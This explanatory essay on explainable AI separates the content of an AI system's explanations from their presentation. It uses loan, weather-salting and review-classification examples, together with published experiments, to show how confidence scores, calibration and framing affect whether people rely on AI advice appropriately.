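# Explanation content and explanation presentation: how confidence displays and framing change what people do with AI advice

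## What an explanation says and how it is shown

Banks, hospitals and other organisations use AI systems to advise their decision-makers. Such a system takes the facts of a case, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, and recommends an action. It often adds reasons, a statement of how likely the recommendation is to be right, or both. The branch of computer science that works on these additions is called explainable AI, or XAI. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) review several hundred papers from the field in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They define an explanation as a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of some part of the reasoning, functioning or behaviour of a model, which is the trained program that makes the prediction. Their list of qualities to look for includes probability information, so a percentage printed beside the advice is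 as much a part of the subject as a list of reasons.

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers a system of this kind and leaves the final decision to them. For one application, the system recommends refusal, and its model estimates a 90% probability that refusal is correct, meaning that the applicant would fail to repay. The bank could show this estimate on the officer's screen in many ways.

| What the officer sees | Can the officer recover the 90%? |
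| --- | --- |
| "Refuse. 90% likely to be correct." | Yes |
| The same sentence in large red type | Yes |
| "Refuse. 10% likely to be wrong." | Yes, by subtraction |
| "Refuse", with a bar filled to the 90 mark on a scale of 0 to 100 | Yes, by reading the scale |
| "Refuse. High confidence." | No, because the phrase covers many scores |
| "Refuse." | No |
| "Refuse. 90% likely to be correct. Two missed payments in the past year." | Yes, and the officer also learns a reason |

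The red type, the subtraction and the bar change only how the screen looks. The vague phrase and the bare "Refuse" give the officer less information, and the missed payments give more. Content is what a reader who understood an explanation perfectly could learn from it. Presentation is the form in which the bank shows that content, including the choice of number, word or chart and the colour, length, tone, order and frame. A frame is the side of a quantity that a sentence describes, such as the 90% that is correct or the 10% that is wrong.

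The 90% is a confidence score, the system's stated probability that its recommendation is correct. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments on people who decide with AI help, describes the usual score as the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model assigns to the label it predicts ("will default", say, as opposed to "will repay"). Many of the systems in the survey show people that number. Others show a labelled category instead, which usually removes information as well as changing the wording.

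### A test for sameness

The right-hand column of the table applies a test from cognitive science. Two displays are informationally equivalent if a reader can work out each in full from the other. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) used the test to ask why people solve some physics and geometry problems faster with a drawing than with sentences stating the same facts. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces the idea of informational equivalence to a 1970s dispute among psychologists over whether the mind stores anything like pictures.

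"90% correct" and "10% wrong" pass the test because either can be worked out by subtracting the other from 100. "High confidence" and "90%" fail, but only in one direction. Suppose the bank's key assigns "high" to every score from 80 to 100. An officer with the key can convert 90% to "high", but nobody can recover the score from "high", because it might have been 81 or 99. If the scores are accurate, 19 in 100 refusals would be wrong at a score of 81, compared with 1 in 100 at 99. *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, the 1978 paper by Simon that defined the test, gives a visual example of the same one-way failure. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent box, and a viewer can see either of two faces as the front. The drawing can always be produced from a three-dimensional description of the box, but a viewer cannot tell from the drawing which description was meant.

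Whether a change affects content or only presentation depends on what the reader knows about the system as well as on the wording. If the model only ever produced scores of 50, 70 and 90, and the officer had a key matching those to "low", "medium" and "high", replacing the scores with words would change only the presentation. Reordering a list of reasons also changes only the presentation if their weights are printed beside them. Without the weights, a list sorted from heaviest to lightest shows the officer which reason counted most, and shuffling it removes that information. A reader may also infer something from the bank's choice of "10% wrong" over "90% correct", in which case the framing conveys information even though the two figures are equivalent.

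Two displays can pass the test and still not be equally useful. Larkin and Simon call two representations computationally equivalent if they are informationally equivalent and any inference that is easy and quick to draw from one is also easy and quick to draw from the other. Their example is a set of points, given either as a table of coordinates or as dots on a graph. The numbers are the same, but a smooth curve or a maximum is easy to see on the graph and hard to find in the table. Similarly, the bank could list forty factors and their weights in alphabetical order, or show the same weights in a bar chart sorted by size. To find the heaviest factor, the officer would have to read all forty lines of the list but only the top bar of the chart.

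How much effort a display saves depends on the reader. Larkin and Simon point out that a chess expert sees an open file (a column of empty squares running towards the opponent) where a novice sees only separate squares, and that students who have not learned to draw inferences from physics diagrams find them largely useless. A chart that helps a credit analyst work faster may not help an applicant at all. Larkin and Simon's account concerns effort, but presentation probably involves more than that. Printing "90%" in red instead of black might alarm someone without making it any easier to read.

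### Following the advice and deciding well

Acceptance means following the AI's recommendation, or rating oneself likely to follow it, whether or not the recommendation is right. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. If the AI recommends refusing a loan and the officer refuses it, she has accepted the advice. She has also over-relied if the applicant would have repaid. If she instead grants the loan and the borrower defaults, she has under-relied.

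Acceptance on its own says very little about the quality of decisions. Take 100 applications on which the system's recommendation is right 80 times, and officers who can only lend or refuse. Someone who accepts everything gets 80 decisions right. Now take three officers who each accept 80 recommendations and overrule 20:

- Anna overrules exactly the 20 bad ones and gets all 100 decisions right.
- Ben overrules at random. About 16 of his reversals hit good recommendations and 4 hit bad ones, so he gets about 68 right.
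- Carla overrules 20 good recommendations, keeps every bad one, and gets 60 right.

All three have an acceptance rate of 80%. A new display that raised the rate to 90% could help or hurt, and nobody could tell which without checking the officers' decisions against the outcomes.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for an explainable AI programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, counts persuasion among the goals of explanation, but only when it results from the user understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions in which providing an explanation did not significantly improve decision quality.

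### What makes a confidence score worth reading

Anna's performance requires a way to tell bad recommendations from good ones. A confidence score might provide one, depending on its calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the recommendations it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

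A system that attaches 70% confidence to every recommendation and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. An officer who uses it for 100 files knows that about 30 of the recommendations are wrong, but the scores don't help her tell which ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant score of 0.6.

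Suppose another system is also right 70% of the time, but assigns 90% confidence to half the files and 50% to the other half. It is right on 45 of the first 50 files and 25 of the other 50, so it is also perfectly calibrated. But 25 of its 30 errors are in the 50% group, so the officer knows which files to focus on.

Researchers often express discrimination as a single number, the area under the curve (AUC or AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant 70% gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The system with two piles gets about 0.74, which is realistic. Yona and colleagues report that published figures for language models answering factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, though the measurements they single out come from GPT-4-generation models, which newer ones have long since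 surpassed. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate, reducing errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also means withholding 52% of the right answers.

Discrimination can also be perfect when calibration is very poor. If a system gave 99% to every right recommendation and 98% to every wrong one, an officer who had noticed the pattern could avoid every mistake, even though 98% is far too high for recommendations that are always wrong. Calibration and discrimination are both properties of the scores, so they are matters of content, and redrawing a constant 70% as a dial improves neither.

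### Why it pays to keep content and presentation apart

If the bank replaces a bare "Refuse" with "90% likely to be correct" in large red type, and acceptance rises, it cannot know whether its officers responded to the number or to the red. It would need to test the number in plain type as well. Real experiments have the same problem. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants judged AI advice on shift plans, with explanations in one design and without them in another. They valued the explanations, and eye tracking showed their attention moving towards the explanation and away from the shift plan they were deciding on. Yet neither acceptance nor confidence in their own decisions changed significantly. The paper attributes this to presentation, saying the explanations were not salient and concise enough. That may be right, but comparing an explanation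 with no explanation changes content and form together, and an easily readable explanation with nothing in it worth acting on could have produced the same result.

The bank needs to know which problem it has because the repairs differ. If the score is always 70%, the bank needs a better model or a better way of computing confidence, and changing the screen would waste money. If the score separates good advice from bad but the officers ignore it, the bank should leave the model alone and improve the screen or train the officers. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, measure the loss from each problem separately, in units of the decision's payoff.

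A good presentation can also hide poor content. Nauta and colleagues collect warnings against confusing a plausible explanation with a correct one, meaning one that is faithful to what the model actually did. One case is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's classification. Some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any information from the model. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted finds it reasonable that the model relied on the bird, but has learned nothing about the model. Conversely, a faithful account of a badly trained model will look wrong, and the viewer may blame the explanation instead of the model.

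The same review sorts twelve qualities of explanations into three groups, according to what its authors call each quality's most prominent dimension.

| Group | Qualities |
| --- | --- |
| Content | Correctness (faithfulness to the model); completeness (how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers); consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations); continuity (similar inputs get similar ones); contrastivity (answers to "why not?" and "what if?"); covariate complexity (how complex the features in the explanation are) |
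| Presentation | Compactness (size); composition (format and organisation); confidence (presence and accuracy of probability information) |
| User | Context (relevance to the user's needs); coherence (fit with prior knowledge and beliefs); controllability (whether the user can influence the explanation) |

The third group is a useful addition, since whether an explanation agrees with what an officer already believes depends on the officer as much as on the screen. Classing confidence as presentation is harder to defend. By the equivalence test, adding "90%" to a bare "Refuse" changes the content, because the officer could not have worked out the number. Only the choice between "90%" and a bar on a scale is presentation. Compactness can also involve either, because a designer can shorten an explanation by tightening its sentences or by dropping reasons, which removes content.

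Of the 312 papers in the review that introduced an explanation method, all from 2014 to 2020, only about one in five tested the method with users. About one in three offered no more than anecdotal evidence that it worked.

### The thesis that presentation is content

In *Perceptions of Explainable AI*, the computer scientist Fabio Michele Russo (2025) sets out to show "how presentation is content", which would mean that the two can't be cleanly separated. He proposes experiments in which people apply for a loan of €50 to €1,000 through a banking app, and a model grants or refuses it. Participants will see the model's reasons as decision trees or text, as counterfactuals (statements of what would have changed the outcome), or as the weights of different factors in numbers, graphs or words. Russo plans to measure what they understand, whether they can act on it, and how their trust changes.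 The paper is a research plan and has no results yet.

He is right that what a person takes away from an explanation depends on its form. Larkin and Simon's work suggests this, and a result proved by Guo and colleagues further supports his thesis. If an ideal decision-maker has the full case file and the model's recommendation, and knows how both relate to the outcome, an explanation computed from that file and recommendation cannot improve their expected performance, because it adds no information about the applicant's chances of repaying. If the explanation helps a real loan officer with the same file, it does so by making the information easier to extract or use, so most of its value to her may lie in its form.

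Content and presentation are still different things, and Russo's own argument depends on the difference. He warns that presentation can bias users while the "correct content that is present underneath the facade" shields practitioners from criticism. This is a good warning, but it only makes sense if content can be correct while its presentation misleads. His planned comparisons need the distinction too. Comparing factor weights shown as numbers with the same weights shown as a graph would test presentation alone. Comparing a counterfactual with a list of weights would not, because "with €200 more income a month you would have got the loan" generally can't be worked out from the list. Russo's first new interface, described in a companion abstract for a doctoral consortium, lets users change some of their details and get a new prediction with its own explanation. Each new prediction adds information,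 so if people understand the model better with this interface than with a static screen, the improvement will be partly due to content.

People always encounter content in some form, but this is not a problem for the equivalence test because it compares one form with another.

Researchers can also measure the information available separately from the information people take away. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, computed the confidence of three language models, now several generations old, from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. They showed about 40 people per model the questions and the models' written explanations, without the confidence scores, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The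 readers' estimates did so with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. Some of the information in the models' confidence therefore didn't reach the readers' estimates. The written explanations may have left out the models' doubt, or the readers may have missed it, and this comparison alone cannot show which.

Separating an explanation's content from its presentation requires knowing how well a perfect reader could do with the information shown. Guo and colleagues calculate this as the best expected performance anyone could reach with that information, using past cases with known outcomes and no human participants. They treat the explanation's effect on real people as a separate quantity that has to be estimated by experiment. The calculated score measures content independently of presentation, so the same factor weights must get the same score whether they are shown as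 numbers or as a graph, even if people perform differently with the two formats.

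## A worked forecast: the value a display carries and the value readers use

A perfect reader's score is easiest to calculate when the outcome is soon known, as with the weather. Wu and colleagues introduce their method with a hypothetical experiment in which a participant sees a forecast of the night's lowest temperature each evening and decides whether to salt a parking lot. If she doesn't salt it and it freezes, she loses 100 points. If she salts it and it doesn't freeze, she loses 10. Otherwise she loses nothing.

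The forecast low is always 5°C, and only the uncertainty varies. The actual low follows a bell curve centred on 5°C with a standard deviation of 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally likely. When the standard deviation is 2 degrees, the low rarely reaches freezing, because 0°C is two and a half standard deviations below the mean. It gets there more often when the standard deviation is 5 degrees, since 0°C is then only one standard deviation below.

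| Spread | Chance of freezing | Average cost of not salting | Average cost of salting | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2°C | 0.62% | 0.62 | 9.94 | Don't salt |
| 3°C | 4.78% | 4.78 | 9.52 | Don't salt |
| 4°C | 10.56% | 10.56 | 8.94 | Salt |
| 5°C | 15.87% | 15.87 | 8.41 | Salt |
| Unknown | 7.96% | 7.96 | 9.20 | Don't salt |

The last row describes a participant who knows these odds but sees no forecast. Her chance of a freeze is the average of the four, 7.96%, so the best she can do is never salt, which scores −7.96 a night. If she can see the spread, she leaves the lot alone at 2 and 3 and salts at 4 and 5. Her average cost is then (0.62 + 4.78 + 8.94 + 8.41) ÷ 4, for a score of −5.69. The difference, 2.27 points, is the value of information. Nobody can expect to gain more than that from a display of this forecast, however good the design. (Salting becomes the cheaper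 choice at a 1-in-11 chance of freezing, about 9.1%. Wu and colleagues put the threshold at 10%, which changes nothing here because no spread falls between the two.)

An experimenter can do this arithmetic before recruiting anyone. Suppose participants earn a dollar a night plus one cent per point, with losses deducted. Never salting pays 92.0 cents on average, and perfect use of the forecast pays 94.3 cents. Many people won't study a chart for an extra 2.3 cents. If participants do equally well with two charts, the reason may be that nobody looked closely at either.

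Published results can look different when compared with the no-display score. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) had people decide when to leave for a bus. With one of their best displays, about half of all decisions earned more than 95% of the best possible payoff, and more than 95% of all decisions earned over 80% of it. Wu and colleagues calculated that a rider who ignored the display and always went to the stop at the same well-chosen minute would average between 90% and 96% of the best possible payoff, depending on the scenario.

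### What the displays leave out

Wu and colleagues imagine four displays for the parking lot. One shows only the mean, 5°C. Another adds an interval that contains the low on 95% of nights. A gradient plot shades likelier temperatures more darkly. An animated plot flashes one possible temperature after another, with likelier ones appearing more often.

The mean alone is useless for this decision, since it reads 5°C every night. A perfect reader who sees it still scores −7.96. Wu and colleagues express the damage as information loss:

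Information loss = (best score with the most informative display − best score with this display) ÷ value of information

For the mean, that is (−5.69 + 7.96) ÷ 2.27, or 100%. For the interval, the gradient and the animation, it is zero, because a perfect reader can get the spread from any of them, though they have to watch the animation for long enough. If real participants reliably do better with the interval than with the gradient, the difference must come from presentation.

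Information loss is a less strict standard than informational equivalence. A fifth display might print "narrow" for spreads of 2 and 3 and "wide" for 4 and 5. Readers couldn't recover the exact spread from the word, so the display wouldn't be equivalent to the interval. It would still lose nothing of value here, because the best action is the same for both spreads under each word. If the penalty for an untreated freeze were 1,000 points instead of 100, salting would be the better choice at a spread of 3 but not at 2, and "narrow" would hide a difference that changes the best action. Whether a vague phrase such as "high confidence" does harm likewise depends on the decision.

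The figure also depends on the set of cases. In the bus experiment, a display showing only the mean arrival time had no information loss, because each pattern of arrivals had a different mean. A perfect reader who had learned the whole set could identify the pattern from that one number. Real riders are unlikely to do this, so an information loss of zero does not mean they will find the information.

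### Two ways to waste a good display

People who have the spread in front of them may still score below −5.69. They may fail to tell risky nights from safe ones, or they may tell them apart and then choose badly. To separate these faults, Wu and colleagues compute a calibrated score. They take each action that people chose, look at how often the lot froze on the nights when they chose it, and replace the action with the best one for that frequency. The calibrated score is what an ideal decision-maker could earn who saw only people's choices and knew how those choices related to the weather. It leads to two formulas:

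- Belief loss = (best score with this display − calibrated score) ÷ value of information
- Optimization loss = (calibrated score − actual score) ÷ value of information

Two invented groups illustrate the formulas. Suppose the first group sees the interval display and salts whenever the interval extends below zero. The interval reaches about two spreads either side of the mean, so at a spread of 2 it runs from 1.1°C to 8.9°C. Its lower end is −0.9°C at a spread of 3 and lower still at 4 and 5, so the group salts at those three spreads. The group's average cost is (0.62 + 9.52 + 8.94 + 8.41) ÷ 4, or about 6.87, so its score is about −6.87.

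The lot freezes on 10.4% of the nights when this group salts, which is just enough to justify salting, and on 0.62% of the nights when it doesn't. Calibration changes neither choice, so the calibrated score is also −6.87. The group has lost 1.18 of the 2.27 available points, about 52%, and under the formulas, this entire loss is belief loss.

The second invented group salts every night and scores −9.20. Its choices never vary, so they carry no information about the forecast. An ideal decision-maker who saw only those choices would know just the average 7.96% chance of freezing, would never salt, and would score −7.96, so the belief loss is 100%. By salting every night instead of never, the group scores 1.24 points below this calibrated score, an optimization loss of about 55%.

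The two losses need different fixes. A clearer chart might help people who can't tell a spread of 3 from a spread of 4. People who read the chart correctly but don't know what to do about a 5% risk need a rule, such as "salt above 9%".

The formulas can give the wrong diagnosis when the only data are yes-or-no decisions. The group that salted at 3, 4 and 5 might have fully understood the forecast but been too afraid of ice. Suppose the experimenter had also asked for the chance of freezing, and the group had answered 1%, 5%, 11% and 16% for the four spreads. Those answers distinguish all four cases, so the belief loss would be zero and the whole 52% would be optimization loss.

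Wu and colleagues give this caveat themselves. A group choosing between two actions can't show any optimization loss if it scores above the no-display baseline. If calibration improved the group's score by switching one of the two choices, the group would take the same action in every case, and a fixed action can't beat the baseline. Wu and colleagues recommend offering a finer range of actions or asking people directly what they believe.

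They had such data from an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2021). Participants in a fantasy sports game used one of four kinds of chart to decide whether to pay for a new player. They also estimated the probability that the team would score higher with the player than without. Their decisions were fairly close to the best possible, but their estimates were much worse, and they would have earned less by acting on them. Calibrating the estimates recovered much of the lost value, which suggests that participants had taken in the information but struggled to express it as a probability. For these estimates, belief loss was lowest with charts made of dots, each standing for an equally likely score, and highest with animated plots, possibly because people stopped watching too soon. Since all four charts carried the same information, this difference was due to presentation.

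### When the reader already has the case

A forecast tells the participant something she can't learn elsewhere, but an AI explanation usually appears beside the facts the program used to produce it. Guo and colleagues adapted the method to this situation in a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

Their Proposition 1 is that an explanation computed from the case and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who has both. It rests on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. If someone can produce one piece of information from another without knowing the true answer, the original is at least as useful for any decision, because she can always produce the second piece and act on that.

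Guo and colleagues apply the theorem in both directions. Suppose a loan officer has the application file, a prediction that the applicant will default, and an explanation that highlights two missed payments. She can ignore the explanation, so having all three is at least as good as having only the file and the prediction. But an ideal officer with only the file and the prediction could run the explanation program herself and get the same highlights, so having those two is at least as good as having all three. For an ideal officer, the two situations are therefore equally valuable. Economists call the explanation a "garbling" of the file and the prediction, because processing them can remove information about the applicant's chances of repaying but can't add any.

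By the same argument, the prediction and any confidence score the bank computes from the file are redundant for an ideal officer who has every input the model used. This officer knows exactly how every combination of income, debts and payment history relates to repayment. Real officers don't know this, so the 90% is still new information to them.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reader whom such an explanation could help, similar to the groups in the parking lot. The first understands the facts only imprecisely, perhaps because the file is forty pages long, and can learn more easily from a short list of reasons. The second has sound beliefs but acts on them erratically. The explanation can help her decide when to follow the model by showing when it is likely to be right.

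In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman, one of the three researchers, describes how this might happen. People have their own ideas about which facts matter, and an explanation lets them compare those ideas with the facts the model used. If a prediction depends heavily on an applicant's postcode, an officer who thinks postcodes mean little has a reason to doubt it. Someone who knows nothing about the subject has no such ideas to compare, and Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation can help a novice like this only if it gives direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

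The proposition also means that researchers should calculate, before an experiment, the most that any explanation could improve people's scores. An explanation can at most help people use everything in the case, so this ceiling is the best score with the full case minus the best score without it. The ceiling is the same for every method of explanation, so a task with a low ceiling is a poor place to test any of them.

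### Highlights on beer and book reviews

Guo and colleagues tried the method on data from an experiment that had disappointed supporters of explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some classified 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. In earlier studies the AI had usually been much more accurate than the people, so they would have done best by copying it. Bansal and colleagues chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone, so that each could correct the other. They also paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

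The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases supporting either the recommended answer or both answers. An "adaptive" version highlighted support for both answers only when the AI was less confident. In one condition, a researcher had chosen the highlights by hand.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% with the recommendation and the confidence score, better than either people or the AI alone. Adding one-sided highlights brought this to 88%, not a statistically significant change. No explanation did significantly better than the confidence score in any of the three tasks.

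In the beer and law-test tasks, one-sided explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, so accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, which kept the averages flat. In the book-review task, however, one-sided highlights raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. Some explanations also made the AI seem more useful without improving accuracy. With hand-chosen adaptive highlights, 70% of people judging beer reviews rated the AI useful, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but their accuracy was no better.

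In their reanalysis of the two review tasks, Guo and colleagues estimate that the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The clearest effect came from highlighting both sides of the beer reviews, which lowered accuracy by about two points (95% confidence interval: one to three).

They argue that their method would have predicted this failure. It takes the decisions people make without explanations, gives them to an ideal decision-maker, and calculates how much better that decision-maker could do if it also had the explanations. For the reviews, the improvement was close to zero for every type of explanation except the one-sided highlights on books. Those highlights alone carried about half of the value available in the book-review task, but most of that value was already in people's decisions, presumably because anyone who can read a review can usually tell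 whether its writer liked the book.

Guo and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People's unaided decisions captured only about 10% to 20% of the available value. Highlighting the words the model relied on raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

This is a sensible account of why one experiment failed and the other succeeded, but it is weaker than a prediction made in advance because Guo and colleagues already knew both results. The near-zero figure also measures only the information in the highlights alone, whereas Proposition 1 implies that explanations mostly help by getting people to use the rest of the case. In the hotel experiment, even words highlighted at random raised accuracy by 7 points, so a low figure can't rule out a benefit.

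The confidence scores also help explain the disappointing result. In each review task the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. The comparison group could therefore already use the scores as a good guide to where the mistakes were, and the highlights had to improve on that.

### What the calculation needs

Every score in this method compares a decision with a true answer, such as whether the parking lot freezes. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can check its refusals only indirectly. Wu and colleagues also exclude questions with no correct answer, such as how a chart makes people feel.

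The forecast's value depends just as much on the payoffs. If an untreated freeze meant losing 20 points instead of 100, not treating the lot would be the best choice at all four spreads, and the forecast's value would fall from 2.27 to zero even with the same display. Real payoffs are often uncertain. For example, doctors may weigh a missed diagnosis differently in a young patient and an old one. When researchers don't know the payoff, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a family of possible payoffs and reporting the worst case.

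The ceiling can also be too low, because people may know things that aren't in the data. A doctor has seen the patient, and a loan officer may have met the applicant. Guo and colleagues test for this by giving the ideal decision-maker people's own decisions along with the case. If its score improves, those people knew something extra, and the higher score becomes the ceiling. The test can detect private knowledge only if people acted on it. With free text, the ceiling can be too high. Every review is unique, so an ideal reader of the data could memorise the answers and score 100%. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews, so their ceilings are estimates that depend on the grouping.

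Finally, someone might decide from an explanation that the payoff itself is wrong. A reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected an applicant because she is transgender and therefore has less secure employment. The officer might grant the loan on principle, even if the prediction is accurate. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the decision problem may be misspecified. If the applicant then defaulted, a benchmark that counts only repayment would score the officer's choice as a mistake and the explanation as harmful.

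## A confidence percentage beside the recommendation

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence score, so the results can't isolate the score's effect. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared people who saw a score with people who didn't. Its 72 crowd workers predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status, and for each one showed how many people in 10 with the same attribute earned that much.

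Participants practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more. For each of these, they made their own prediction, saw the AI's help, chose which prediction to submit, and immediately learned whether that prediction was right. A correct answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2.

Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, rounded and worded as "correct N times out of 10" on similar individuals. The experiment varied two other things. Some participants saw the AI's prediction, while others had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the prediction. Some also knew that their AI lacked the person's marital status, which they could see themselves. There were eight conditions, with nine people in each. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of profiles from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%. They had checked that the scores were well calibrated, and the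 AI was right on 75% of the profiles.

The study measured acceptance by how often participants took the AI's prediction when it differed from their own, or how often they handed the case to the AI when they couldn't see its prediction. Without confidence scores, acceptance stayed about the same whatever the model's confidence. With scores, it was much higher when confidence was above 80% and, if anything, slightly lower when confidence was below 60%. The pattern was the same when participants couldn't see the prediction. In a follow-up, nine people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction instead of a score, and their acceptance varied as little with the model's confidence as it had without scores.

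So participants placed their trust better when they had the score. Their final predictions were no more accurate, though.

### How a percentage can improve a decision

The confidence score helps a user who follows the AI only when it is more likely than she is to be right. Suppose the bank's system is well calibrated and shows 90% on 50 loan applications and 60% on another 50. It will then be right on 45 of the first group and 30 of the second, or 75 in all.

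Two loan officers, Elena and David, would each get 70 files right without help. Elena knows the small family businesses that make up most of the 60% files. She would get 40 of the 60% files and 30 of the 90% files right. David struggles with the same files as the AI. He would get 28 of the 60% files and 42 of the 90% files right.

| What the officer does | Elena | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always uses own judgement | 70 right | 70 right |
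| Always follows the AI | 75 right | 75 right |
| Follows the AI at 90%, uses own judgement at 60% | 85 right | 73 right |

The last row shows what the officers would do if each knew only their overall 70% success rate and assumed it applied to every file. Elena would make 10 more correct decisions than if she had copied the AI, but David would make fewer. If he knew that he was right on only 56% of the harder files, he would follow the AI on those too, just as he would have without a score, and get 75 right.

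Elena also has to know roughly how often she is right. If she believed she was right 95% of the time, she would never follow the AI and would stay at 70. If she believed she was right only half the time, she would always follow it and get 75. If her estimate were anywhere between 60% and 90%, she would follow the AI when it showed 90% confidence and use her own judgment when it showed 60%.

The score can only change decisions on which the officer and the AI disagree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is then right. Call the AI's chance of being right *a* and the officer's *h*, and suppose that among files with the same odds their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right with probability

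*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

The AI is right in more than half of its disagreements with an officer exactly when *a* is greater than *h*. On the 60% files, where Elena is right 80% of the time, the AI is right in only 27% of their disagreements. On the 90% files, it is right in 86%. If an officer and the AI made exactly the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and even a perfect score would not change the officer's decisions.

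Participants in the income task were in David's position. They were right 65% of the time on their own, and they were less accurate than the AI in every band of confidence. When the AI's confidence was high, they accepted its predictions more often, but they already agreed with it on most of those profiles. When its confidence was low, relying on their own predictions was no better. Zhang and colleagues had hoped that knowing a person's marital status would give participants an edge over an AI that lacked it. But this AI was right 83% of the time in testing, against 84% for a version that included marital status, so knowing it could correct few of the AI's errors.

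People also often misjudge how likely they are to be right. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), 659 people identified handwritten digits and 665 judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Participants were usually overconfident about their choices, more so with the reviews. An overconfident officer will sometimes keep her own answer when the score should have changed her mind.

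### Showing the score and hiding it

If the comparison of odds matters, the effect of a score should depend on how good the AI is relative to its users. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) varied the AI's relative skill in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*. In their experiment, 135 people sorted pictures obscured by visual noise into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Each person worked with one of three image classifiers. One was worse than people at the task, one was about as good, and one was better. For each of 192 pictures, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one.

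About half saw only the AI's top choice, highlighted in green. The others saw all 16 categories shaded green, with darker shades where the AI was more confident.

| AI's accuracy | Effect of showing confidence on odds of changing one's answer | Effect on odds of a correct final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below people's | 56% higher | 23% lower |
| Similar to people's | 41% higher | No significant effect |
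| Above people's | 30% lower | 14% higher |

These changes in accuracy are small. If 80% of final answers would have been right without the display, 14% higher odds would bring this to about 82%, and 23% lower odds would bring it to about 75%. With the best classifier, participants changed their answers less often and did better. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who were sure of their own answer could see when the AI's confidence was low and ignore its advice. The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, so its scores may have misled people, but the experiment can't separate the effects of poor accuracy from those of poor calibration.

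It also cannot separate the effect of confidence from that of the list of alternatives. People who saw the shades also learned the AI's second and third choices and could have switched to one of those, so a higher rate of changed answers is not quite the same as higher acceptance. The analysis Tejeda Lemus and colleagues describe adjusts for the noise in each picture but not for differences between participants. With only 20 to 24 people in each group, a few unusually good or bad performers could have produced some of the difference.

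In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in pictures by choosing from six labels. Participants answered first with the labels in random order, then with them ranked by an AI. The second time, about half also saw the AI's probability for each label, shown as a percentage and as a bar coloured from red to green.

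Before seeing the AI's ranking of the labels, participants were right 36% of the time but were 43% confident on average. The real gap was probably wider, because the researchers counted each confidence rating at the bottom of its range, recording "80–99%" as 80%. With the ranking alone, accuracy was 52% and confidence was 56%. When participants also saw the probabilities, accuracy was 57% and confidence was 58%, which was not significantly more confident than with the ranking alone. The probabilities therefore nearly closed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making people more accurate.

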